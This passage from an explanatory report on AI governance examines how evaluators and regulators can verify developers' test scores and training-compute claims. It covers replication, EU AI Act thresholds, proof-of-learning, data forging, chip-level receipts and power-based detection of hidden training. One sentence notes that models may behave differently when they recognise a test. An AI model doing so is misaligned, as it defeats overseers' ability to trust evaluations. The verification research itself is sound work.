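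| An outsider repeating the developer's test | Exposes coding errors, biased scoring and sensitivity to prompts or temperature | Faults in the test itself recur in the repeat |

Trask and colleagues warn that questions sent through the developer's ordinary interface could accidentally end up in later training data, even if the developer has promised not to log them.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own programming agent. This protects against an unfairly weak harness, but a bug in Codex could then distort both the evaluator's score and OpenAI's, so the two scores could agree and both be wrong.

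Replication requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to get. Small differences are common even between honest evaluators. For example, Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs only the 484 problems that work on its computers, and the missing 16 could change a score by up to about three points.

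The Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Results near a threshold are the hardest to confirm by repetition. Suppose a developer reports 18% on a test where 20% would trigger stricter safeguards. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points, so a second run could easily give 15% or 21% without contradicting the first. The test would need almost 1,500 tasks for the two-point gap to equal two standard errors.

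Repeated runs of SWE-bench Pro would not have fixed its broken tasks. Finding them requires what the Forum calls a methodology review, in which experts examine whether the test measures what it is meant to. Replication is still necessary because the experts can't detect errors that occur only when the test runs.

### Why a low score is harder to verify

If a model breaks into a test computer, an expert can confirm from the transcript that the attack works. One success demonstrates the ability, provided that the model didn't cheat or remember the solution. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or refused to help, that the harness was weak, that the budget was too small, or that the task was broken. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern that evaluators raise in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

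In the earlier formula, the false-accept rate for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the probability that a model with the ability scores low anyway. If poor elicitation (failure to draw out what the model can do) makes that probability 30%, a low score multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by at most 3.3. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is absent rises to at most 77%, even if the attestation is perfect. Stronger elicitation would raise this figure.

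The token limit alone can change the result. OpenAI's playbook cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated computer networks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. A developer that prefers a low score could set the limit at 10 million tokens and still report every detail truthfully.

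An evaluation can also miss rare successes. If a model completes an attack in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, but an intruder who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. At $10 an attempt, a success would cost about $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

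A low score is credible only if the evaluator can choose its own harness, test a version of the model that doesn't refuse the tasks, and take enough time to improve its methods after early failures. METR received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. But time is often short. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and had to reduce the scope of its work. A voluntary standard for evaluators says they often need at least 20. If a score is still rising when time or money runs out, OpenAI advises reporting it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

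## Checking the reported compute of a training run

Developers estimate training compute instead of counting each arithmetic operation, and a small change in one assumption can determine which legal duties apply to the model. The total should otherwise be easier to verify than a test score, because nobody has to judge what a success is.

### Who must report, and when

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act to models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and carries "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model,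 reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their use of chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

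If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer doesn't notify the Commission and only has to keep monitoring its compute. The Commission therefore doesn't automatically receive estimates just below the threshold, which are the ones most worth checking. But according to the Commission, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and the EU's AI Office can request it. Developers of some open models below the threshold are exempt.

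A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Whether it has those duties can therefore depend on another company's estimate of the original compute.

### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. The table shows how it applies this rule.

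| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main run on a large body of data) and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Training earlier weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model that this one learns from (distillation) | No |
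| Exploratory research, and data-generation experiments that fail | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

The Commission's list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The general rule covers it because the training changes the model's weights. The compute used to generate the answers should count too, because they are private synthetic data. But the Commission excludes the training of separate reward models, which score the answers.

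A failed pre-training run isn't listed either. If the developer abandons the weights and keeps only what it learned, the exclusion for research seems to apply. If it starts again from a saved checkpoint of the failed run, the compute up to that checkpoint counts. The total is hard to verify from outside because the chips do the same arithmetic in both cases, so a verifier would have to know what happened to the weights afterwards.

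### Two estimates of one run

The Commission accepts any sensible method of estimation and describes two. The first starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each of the model's parameters (its weights) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more per parameter. For example, the Commission estimates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

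The second method starts from the machines and is the calculation already described:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 chips for 20 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. At peak speed, the chips would perform 2.76 × 10^25 operations. The actual total depends on utilisation.

| Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
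|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 35% | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 36.2% | 1.00 × 10^25 | At the threshold |
| 40% | 1.11 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.38 × 10^25 | Yes |

For the same run, a developer that assumes 35% does not have to notify, but one that assumes 40% does. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

The guidelines accept an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 could therefore stand for anything from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. The true figure is safely under the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and safely over it only if the estimate is above 1.43 × 10^25. Between those two values, a developer can be on the wrong side of the threshold and still meet the accuracy rule. The Commission requires developers to document their assumptions, so a verifier can at least ask where the 35%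 came from.

#### Where honest estimates differ

To save memory, training software often discards results from the forward pass and recalculates them later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The guidelines let developers leave out the extra two. In the example, a utilisation of 40% measured on the chips could correspond to 30% under the guidelines, which would lower the compute figure from 1.11 × 10^25 to 8.3 × 10^24.

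The peak speed also depends on the number format, because many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, so the verifier needs to know which format the run used.

The first formula applies to dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute. For reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the formula can greatly understate it. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10. Generation requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, while training takes six. Generating the answers therefore takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. A developer that counted only the tokens used in training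 would leave out 77% of the total.

#### Comparing the two

If a developer supplies the figures for both formulas, a verifier can calculate the utilisation that would make them agree. Suppose the developer of the model in the example reports 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a plausible utilisation of 35%. If the developer reported only 5 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 11%, and the verifier should ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. An implied utilisation above 100% would be impossible.

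This comparison can expose a careless or clumsy report, but all the figures come from the developer, who can choose ones that agree with each other. An outsider can try the same calculation with published figures. For one of its examples, the Commission took 370,000 GPU-hours from a model's public documentation and had to assume the utilisation. For a closed model, the numbers of parameters, tokens and GPU-hours may all be trade secrets, in which case an outside estimate depends mostly on guesses.

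### What a cloud company's records add

If a developer rents its chips from another company, that company has a record of how many the developer used and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" based on these records. The audits are meant to enforce possible American limits on how much compute foreign cloud companies may supply to certain customers, but the same records could support or contradict a developer's report.

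The cloud company collects its allocation logs, which show the chips assigned to each customer, along with its bills and any measurements of utilisation or power. It calculates each customer's compute with the second formula, adds up the jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. It then reports twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, or to an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default value or an estimate from power use if the company can't measure utilisation.

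The default doesn't settle whether a run close to a threshold crossed it. The records may confirm that the developer used 16,000 chips for 20 days, or 7.68 million chip-hours, but they don't show whether utilisation was 35% or 40%. Bills are more useful for setting an upper limit. At 10^15 FLOP a second per chip, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.78 million chip-hours, even at full utilisation. A bill for fewer chip-hours would show that the run stayed under that threshold whatever the utilisation, provided that the developer used no other chips.

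A developer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald think the companies would need to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. The logs may not show what a job was for. A customer's total may include research, tests and serving the finished model, so an auditor who wants the figure for one training run has to rely on the developer's labels or examine the jobs.

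Bills have an advantage over the developer's own logs because a false bill has to agree with the accounts of two companies. But some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud company, so a single business controls both sets of accounts. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and acknowledge that most of the methods they describe depend to some degree on trusting whoever supplies the documents.

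### Saving a record that others can re-run

Bills can show that a developer used the chips, but a verifier needs evidence from the training run to show that the developer used them to train a particular model.

At each step of training, the software takes a batch of data, calculates how to adjust the weights and updates them slightly. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whoever trains a model should save checkpoints of the weights during training, together with a list of the data in each batch. A verifier can then pick a checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one and check whether the resulting weights are nearly the same. The verifier needs to repeat only some of the steps, and repeating more of them gives it more confidence.

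The proposal was meant for settling disputes over who owns a model and for paying strangers who help to train one. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from the final weights to invent a training history takes at least as much computation as training. That would deter a thief who wants to claim a model without doing much computation. It might not deter a developer that wants to hide part of its compute, because the developer has already done the real training and might be willing to use more computation to produce a false history.

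Researchers later showed that verifiers using early schemes of this kind could accept false records. In response, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) set the stricter goal of checks that hold against any developer with a feasible amount of computing power, even one that uses more than the original training run did. The paper builds on a broader framework that Shavit published the same year for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs.

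Their procedure works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every item of training data and combines the hashes with a short random number to produce a seed.
2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item changes both completely, so the developer can't easily adjust the data afterwards to fit weights it already has.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints. It gives the verifier a transcript consisting of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
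4. The verifier recalculates the seed and tests a small sample of the data against every checkpoint.
5. It re-runs any segment between two checkpoints that looks suspicious.

The test in step 4 relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on data it has just trained on than on similar data it has never seen. If the transcript is accurate, this advantage jumps at the checkpoint that follows the data being tested. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require re-running the training. Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a sample of 1% of the data, their new checks use 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

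Rounding can make an honest re-run differ slightly from the original, so for step 5 they use the relative error:

error = distance between the re-run and reported weights / average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

If training moved the weights by a distance of 10 and the re-run ended 0.2 away from the reported checkpoint, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set limit.

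#### Too little training and too much

A developer may overstate how much training it did, perhaps to impress customers, or understate it to stay below a threshold. Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of false report on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. When they secretly skipped some of the declared data, a test that takes little compute could distinguish honest segments from those with even small omissions. When they secretly added data, the same test did not detect it, because a verifier can't test data it doesn't know about.

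Re-running the altered segment exposed the extra data, both when the segment had 50% more of the same kind of text and when it had an extra 5% of computer code. But the verifier has to pick the right segment to re-run. A large addition to one segment moves the weights unusually far, which flags that segment for checking, but modest additions to a few segments would escape detection.

This gap matters less for compute than for the content of the data. An extra 5% in one of 18 segments increases the total compute by only 0.3%, although it might be enough to teach the model something dangerous. To hide a large amount of compute, a developer has to add data to many segments or in noticeable amounts. If it added data to 100 of 1,000 segments, re-running 29 random segments would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the sampling formula given earlier. Choi and colleagues also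 assume that a developer will lie only if it probably won't be caught, so even a lower chance of detection may deter it.

The paper doesn't claim that its method is provably secure, and its test with GPT-2 was small. By the first formula, the test took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU's threshold. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and the developer can't hash it in advance. The proof therefore doesn't cover compute spent on reinforcement learning, even though that compute counts towards the legal total.

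### How large an error to accept

Even with a fixed order of data, the allowed error leaves some room for cheating. In "data forging", a developer swaps a batch in the record for another that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and blames the small difference on rounding. Several researchers had argued that this made it impossible to establish what data a model was trained on. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the difference looks like rounding.

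Researchers trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters, and repeated the training steps on the same and on different GPUs. The distance between the original weights and those from an honest re-run with 32-bit numbers was at most one part in a million. When existing forging methods replaced a whole batch, the distance was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest one. A verifier that knows the size of honest errors would notice this immediately.

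The margin shrank with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for large models because it is faster. Replacing a whole batch still produced errors about 100 times larger than those from an honest run. But if only one example in a batch of 100 was false, the error was about the same size as rounding error or ten times larger, so the verifier could miss it. This is tolerable for a compute report, since the false batch contains as many examples as the real one and the total doesn't change. It would be a serious weakness in checking a claim that the developer never used a particular document.

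A limit on how far a re-run may differ from the original can reject an honest record if it was set on the wrong hardware, as with checks on a service's answers. Suliman and colleagues found that honest re-runs of a small image model differed by about 10^-8 on the type of GPU that had trained it, but by as much as 10^-6 on another type. The difference was exactly zero with the same hardware, the same software and fixed settings.

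### Using a referee to settle disagreements

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same training task to two companies and trusts neither. If the companies return different weights, a referee finds out which one is wrong without repeating the task.

Suppose a training run has 8,000 steps, and each company saved a hash of its training state every 400 steps. The referee compares the two lists and finds the first interval that ends in different hashes. Both companies re-run that interval, saving a hash every 20 steps, then re-run the first 20-step interval that ends in different hashes, saving a hash after every step. After repeating 420 steps, or about 5% of the run, they have found the first step where their results differ. The referee then compares hashes of the individual operations in that step and has to calculate only the first operation on which the companies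 disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

The referee always reaches the right answer if at least one company is honest. This requires two honest companies to get exactly the same result, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. The software made training a one-billion-parameter model take 67% longer on one type of GPU and 374% longer on an older one. At the lower figure, a 20-day run would take 33 days. The slowdown would be greater for a large run, because the software supports only 32-bit numbers and most large runs use faster formats. The software also works on only one GPU at a time, and Arun and colleagues leave extending it to thousands of connected chips for future work.

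Re-running would be more realistic for settling disputes over sampled segments than for checking a whole run, because no developer is likely to pay another company to repeat a run that cost tens of millions of dollars. A contractor re-runs a segment, and if the result doesn't match the developer's checkpoint, a regulator with modest equipment settles the dispute. When results are exactly reproducible, the developer can't blame the mismatch on rounding.

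In Verde the client writes the training program, but in a compute audit the developer writes it. An exact match over the whole run proves that the declared program turns the declared starting weights and data into the final model. Undeclared compute could still have gone into the starting weights or the data. The seed method that Choi and colleagues propose makes it very hard to pass off trained weights as a random start. But if the data is synthetic, the record doesn't show how much compute it took to generate, or how many samples the developer threw away. That part of the EU total has to come from other records.

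### What zero-knowledge proofs of training cover

In principle, a developer could prove every training step cryptographically without revealing the data or the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The small GPT-2 run described above had 18,000 steps, so even at 15 minutes each, the proof would take more than six months. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

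In October 2026, Liang and colleagues published a system they call a proof of training. It proves a finished model's score, but not that any training took place. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text. After the developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor chooses the texts, and the developer proves the resulting score without revealing the weights. The main operations took 41–59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second.

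The system is fast because its proof doesn't cover the training steps. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the proof can't show how many there were. A good score suggests a lot of training, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given score, so a verifier can't precisely estimate compute from a score. The system is more useful for checking test results, because a developer can't adapt the model's weights to questions that the auditor chooses later. Checking a compute claim still requires re-running part of the training.

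### Who could re-run the training, and what they would see

A verifier that re-runs a segment needs the data, the code and the full training state at the segment's start. For a model with 100 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers, the weights take up 400 gigabytes, and a common training method stores another 800 gigabytes of running averages. A thousand such checkpoints would fill 1.2 petabytes, and each one contains a complete copy of a valuable model. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can keep the data, code and checkpoints secret.

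The verifier also needs a lot of computing power. Re-running 29 of the 1,000 segments of a 10^25 FLOP training run takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. The 16,000 chips in the example would finish this in 14 hours, but a regulator with 160 of them would need 58 days.

| Who re-runs the segments | What leaves the developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
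| A regulator or auditor on its own machines | Data, code and checkpoints | Needs suitable chips and very good security |
| A neutral data centre | The same material, but it stays inside the centre | Both sides must trust the centre |
| Another AI or cloud company | Data, code and checkpoints | It may be a competitor, or may collude |
| The developer, following the verifier's instructions | Finer checkpoints and the material for a few steps | The verifier may pick the wrong steps |

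Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider using the neutral data centre for agreements between governments. All parties would have to be confident that the centre couldn't leak anything about the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might hand over only hashes at first, then supply the matching data and weights inside the secure centre. The verifier would learn less this way, but the centre would still have to hold the actual data and weights during the re-run.

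Choi and colleagues also suggest letting the developer do most of the recomputation. The verifier picks a segment, and the developer repeats it on its own chips, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter pieces, and they repeat the process until a piece is small enough for the verifier to re-run. If a segment is a thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP run and the developer divides it into 100 pieces, each piece takes 10^20 FLOP. A hundred chips running at 40% of their peak could do that in about 42 minutes.

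Re-running only one piece takes less compute but is less likely to catch a false step. If the developer confines the false step to one of the 100 pieces, a verifier that picks a piece at random has a 1% chance of finding it, even if it started with the right segment. Verde avoids this problem because a second company has repeated the whole segment, so the referee knows where the two records diverge. A verifier working alone can look for pieces in which the weights moved unusually far, but otherwise it has to re-run many more pieces.

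## Looking for computing left out of the report

A verifier can check a declared training run by re-running part of it, but has nothing to re-run when checking the claim that the developer made no other large run. That claim also covers every chip the developer could have used, for every hour of the period.

But a large run uses chip capacity, which is limited and which the verifier can count. If the declared work filled all of it, there was no room for a hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates this accounting for known data centres from the task of finding unknown data centres or large scattered collections of chips, which sensors inside known sites can't do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and Baker and colleagues count satellite images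 among the less robust supplements to their main methods. The rest of this section assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are.

### Subtracting the declared work from a site's capacity

Compute accounting matches all the computing a site could have done against the uses declared for it.

1. The verifier counts the chips.
2. It multiplies their number by their peak speed and the length of the period, which gives an upper limit on the site's work.
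3. It verifies each declared use and subtracts the share of capacity that this use needed.
4. It treats whatever remains as room for undeclared work.

The largest run that could fit in the remainder is

hidden compute = chips × peak speed × seconds × unexplained share × utilisation

A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, could perform at most 3.15 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the verifier accounts for 98% of this capacity, the other 2% leaves room for 6.3 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, or about 2.5 × 10^25 at a realistic utilisation of 40%. That is two and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The missing 2% could be 2,000 chips running all year or the whole site running for about a week.

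| Share of capacity accounted for | Equivalent chips left over all year | Possible hidden run at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 98% | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 99.2% | 800 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

To exclude a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at this site, the verifier must account for about 99.2% of the capacity. Small errors have a large effect because the remainder is the difference between two large numbers. If the 98% is uncertain by plus or minus one percentage point, the remainder could hold a hidden run of anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

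When the verifier subtracts declared work from total capacity, it should count chip-time rather than operations performed. A training run at 40% utilisation may occupy its chips the whole time, because they are waiting for data when they aren't computing. If the verifier subtracted only the operations, 60% of the capacity would wrongly appear free. But to subtract chip-time, the verifier needs to know how much time the work required. Suppose a developer declares a run on 16,000 chips that took 20 days at 30% utilisation. If the same program can reach 40% on the same chips, the run needed only 15 days, and the remaining five leave room for 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP of other work. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation that a given workload could achieve as an open research problem.

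Idle time causes a similar problem. Chips break down, wait for repairs or sit unused between jobs, and at a site of this size, an unverified claim that they were idle 5% of the time could hide a run of 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier can't check an idle hour by re-running work, so it needs some record of what the chips were doing.

### Six sources of evidence, and which of them exist

Baker and colleagues draw on 18 expert interviews and the existing literature to describe six "layers" of verification for agreements between states. The layers cover the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and smaller activities are deliberately out of scope.

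| Layer | What it would provide | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Protected logs of what each chip did | Secure start-up and enclaves exist, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Designs |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power and other measurements, to compare with the expected total | Sensors exist, and researchers have tested some on single chips |
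| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Has precedents and could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Has precedents and could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Exists, but other countries can't easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues believe that a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, but they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, so the six layers are better read as a research plan than as a description of a working system.

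#### Recording what enters and leaves the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for a tap at the boundary of a data centre. A device on every connection to the outside world computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them. The developer sends that data to a secure facility, where a replay of the declared work should produce the same outputs.

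Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive optical splitters copy the light signal on the way to the verifier, so the developer can check that only hashes go out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

The tap can't stop a hidden run or observe it directly. It is meant to make the results useless, because the developer couldn't take them out of the building or serve a hidden model to customers without creating traffic it would later have to explain. Someone must also watch the building for connections that bypass the tap. Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay to other research, and they leave taps between the chips, which could capture the calculations more directly, to a later paper.

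#### Limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate

Another proposal, which Scher and Thiergart explore, is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips exchange updates to the weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one set of updates is 200 gigabytes. If the link between two groups carried only one gigabyte a second, the exchange would take more than three minutes, whereas a training step normally takes about a second.

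The same link could easily carry answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token in a streamed answer comes with about 200 bytes of packaging, so one gigabyte a second can carry roughly five million tokens a second. A bandwidth limit can therefore obstruct large training runs without obstructing inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests.

The size of the groups also matters. A group of 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 operations in about 290 days without any fast link to another group. Some kinds of training need little communication. In the *INTELLECT-2* project, for example, strangers' computers generated text for reinforcement learning over ordinary connections. Bandwidth limits would therefore slow the largest conventional runs, but the verifier would still have to account for how the chips spent their time. *Toward a Global Regime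 for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses a related proposal, the "fixed set", in which chips can communicate at full speed only within a predetermined group.

#### Chips that issue receipts

Accounting would be much easier if each chip kept a trustworthy record of its own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and everything outside it, and can read all the information and instructions passing in either direction. It can also read part of the chip's internal state, and encrypt and sign data.

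The guarantee processor could therefore issue a signed receipt for every workload, recording which program ran, for how long and with how many operations. The verifier would add up the receipts and compare the total with the chips' capacity. If each processor numbered its receipts in sequence, a missing number would reveal an omitted job. An enclave's attestation identifies the software that one enclave loaded but does not show what the chip did at other times.

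Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building flexHEGs into new chips and retrofitting them to existing ones. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes flexHEGs as conceptual. If they are built, they might support counting operations, among other uses. The sealed box would also be in the developer's building, where an enclave's physical protection is weakest.

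### Measurements on real chips

Sensors have more experimental evidence than any other part of this programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulation and financial modelling also draw a lot of power for long periods, so a plain reading of power use is not enough to identify AI computing. Three studies from 2026 used more detailed signals from real chips.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into NVIDIA's chips, which measure things such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe, but with a detector that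 is trained only on declared work and flags anything that looks different.

| | Rahman and Tajdari, June | Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Kimpson, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine internal counters, read once a second | Supply current, 10 million readings a second | Supply current, 200,000 readings a second |
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA models | One NVIDIA H200 | One NVIDIA H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 1,610 five-second recordings, 17 language models and 25 other jobs | 23.4 hours, one small language model |
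| Main result | 98.2% correct on training or not | 97% correct on training, inference or other work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows with undeclared training flagged |
| False alarms | 3.06% of non-training windows | Part of the 3% of errors | 0.6% of inference windows, 0.1% of idle ones |
| Hardest disguised training | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% detected |

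The last row shows that when a developer disguises training as other work, a detector that has no examples of the disguise can miss it. The disguise often slows the training.

#### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari expected the extra arithmetic of the backward pass, which inference doesn't need, to be detectable in energy use and in the pattern of activity over time. They fed the counter readings to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When they trained it on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it still classified more than 99% of ordinary workloads correctly. But a detector trained on a single consumer chip often did no better than guessing on data-centre chips.

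Even a false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high if undeclared training is rare. Suppose 1% of a site's windows contain it. The detector flags 98.9% of training windows. Out of 10,000 windows, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 with training and wrongly flag 303 others, so about three in four alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari's detector outputs a probability, so the verifier could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

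The counters are only as reliable as the software that reads them, which the developer controls. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need protected access to the counters, a signed connection to the verifier, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Their 98.2% measures how well the signal separates workloads, assuming these protections are in place.

#### Current in the power cable

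A probe around the cable avoids that dependence, because software on the chip can't alter the verifier's instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the most recognisable part of training was the optimiser update, when the software adjusts the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips briefly, and inference has no equivalent. The probe is more reliable, but the verifier needs physical access to the hardware and, probably, a continuous presence at the site.

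Kimpson ran his detector continuously for a day, as a real monitor would. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of undeclared training inside declared inference, each between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But only about half an hour of that was inference, and the chip was idle for the rest. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

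The false-alarm rate also has to be low enough for the number of chips. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor and raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would need a way to combine the alarms, perhaps by investigating only when hundreds of chips raise them together, though no one has tested this.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a run that calculated changes to the weights and then discarded them. This is less of a drawback for compute accounting, because the aim is to find unexplained use of any kind. The same monitor could also help confirm that idle hours were idle.

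Both studies of electrical current used an H200 belonging to the hosting company Amodo Design, and each monitored one chip at a time. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights. The results show that the electrical signal is informative, but not how well the method works on thousands of chips that share a power supply and run large models.

### Simulated power for a whole data centre

A meter on the main supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether such a meter could detect training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so all their detection rates come from simulated power traces.

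The idea depends on a regular cycle in large training runs. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with it. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

In practice the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or connections become congested. A standard test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs without drift, but only 23% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used Viterbi tracking, a method that astronomers also use to search for faint gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute trace into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the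 path through the frames with the highest score:

score = average of (strength of the rhythm above the background − penalty for each change of frequency)

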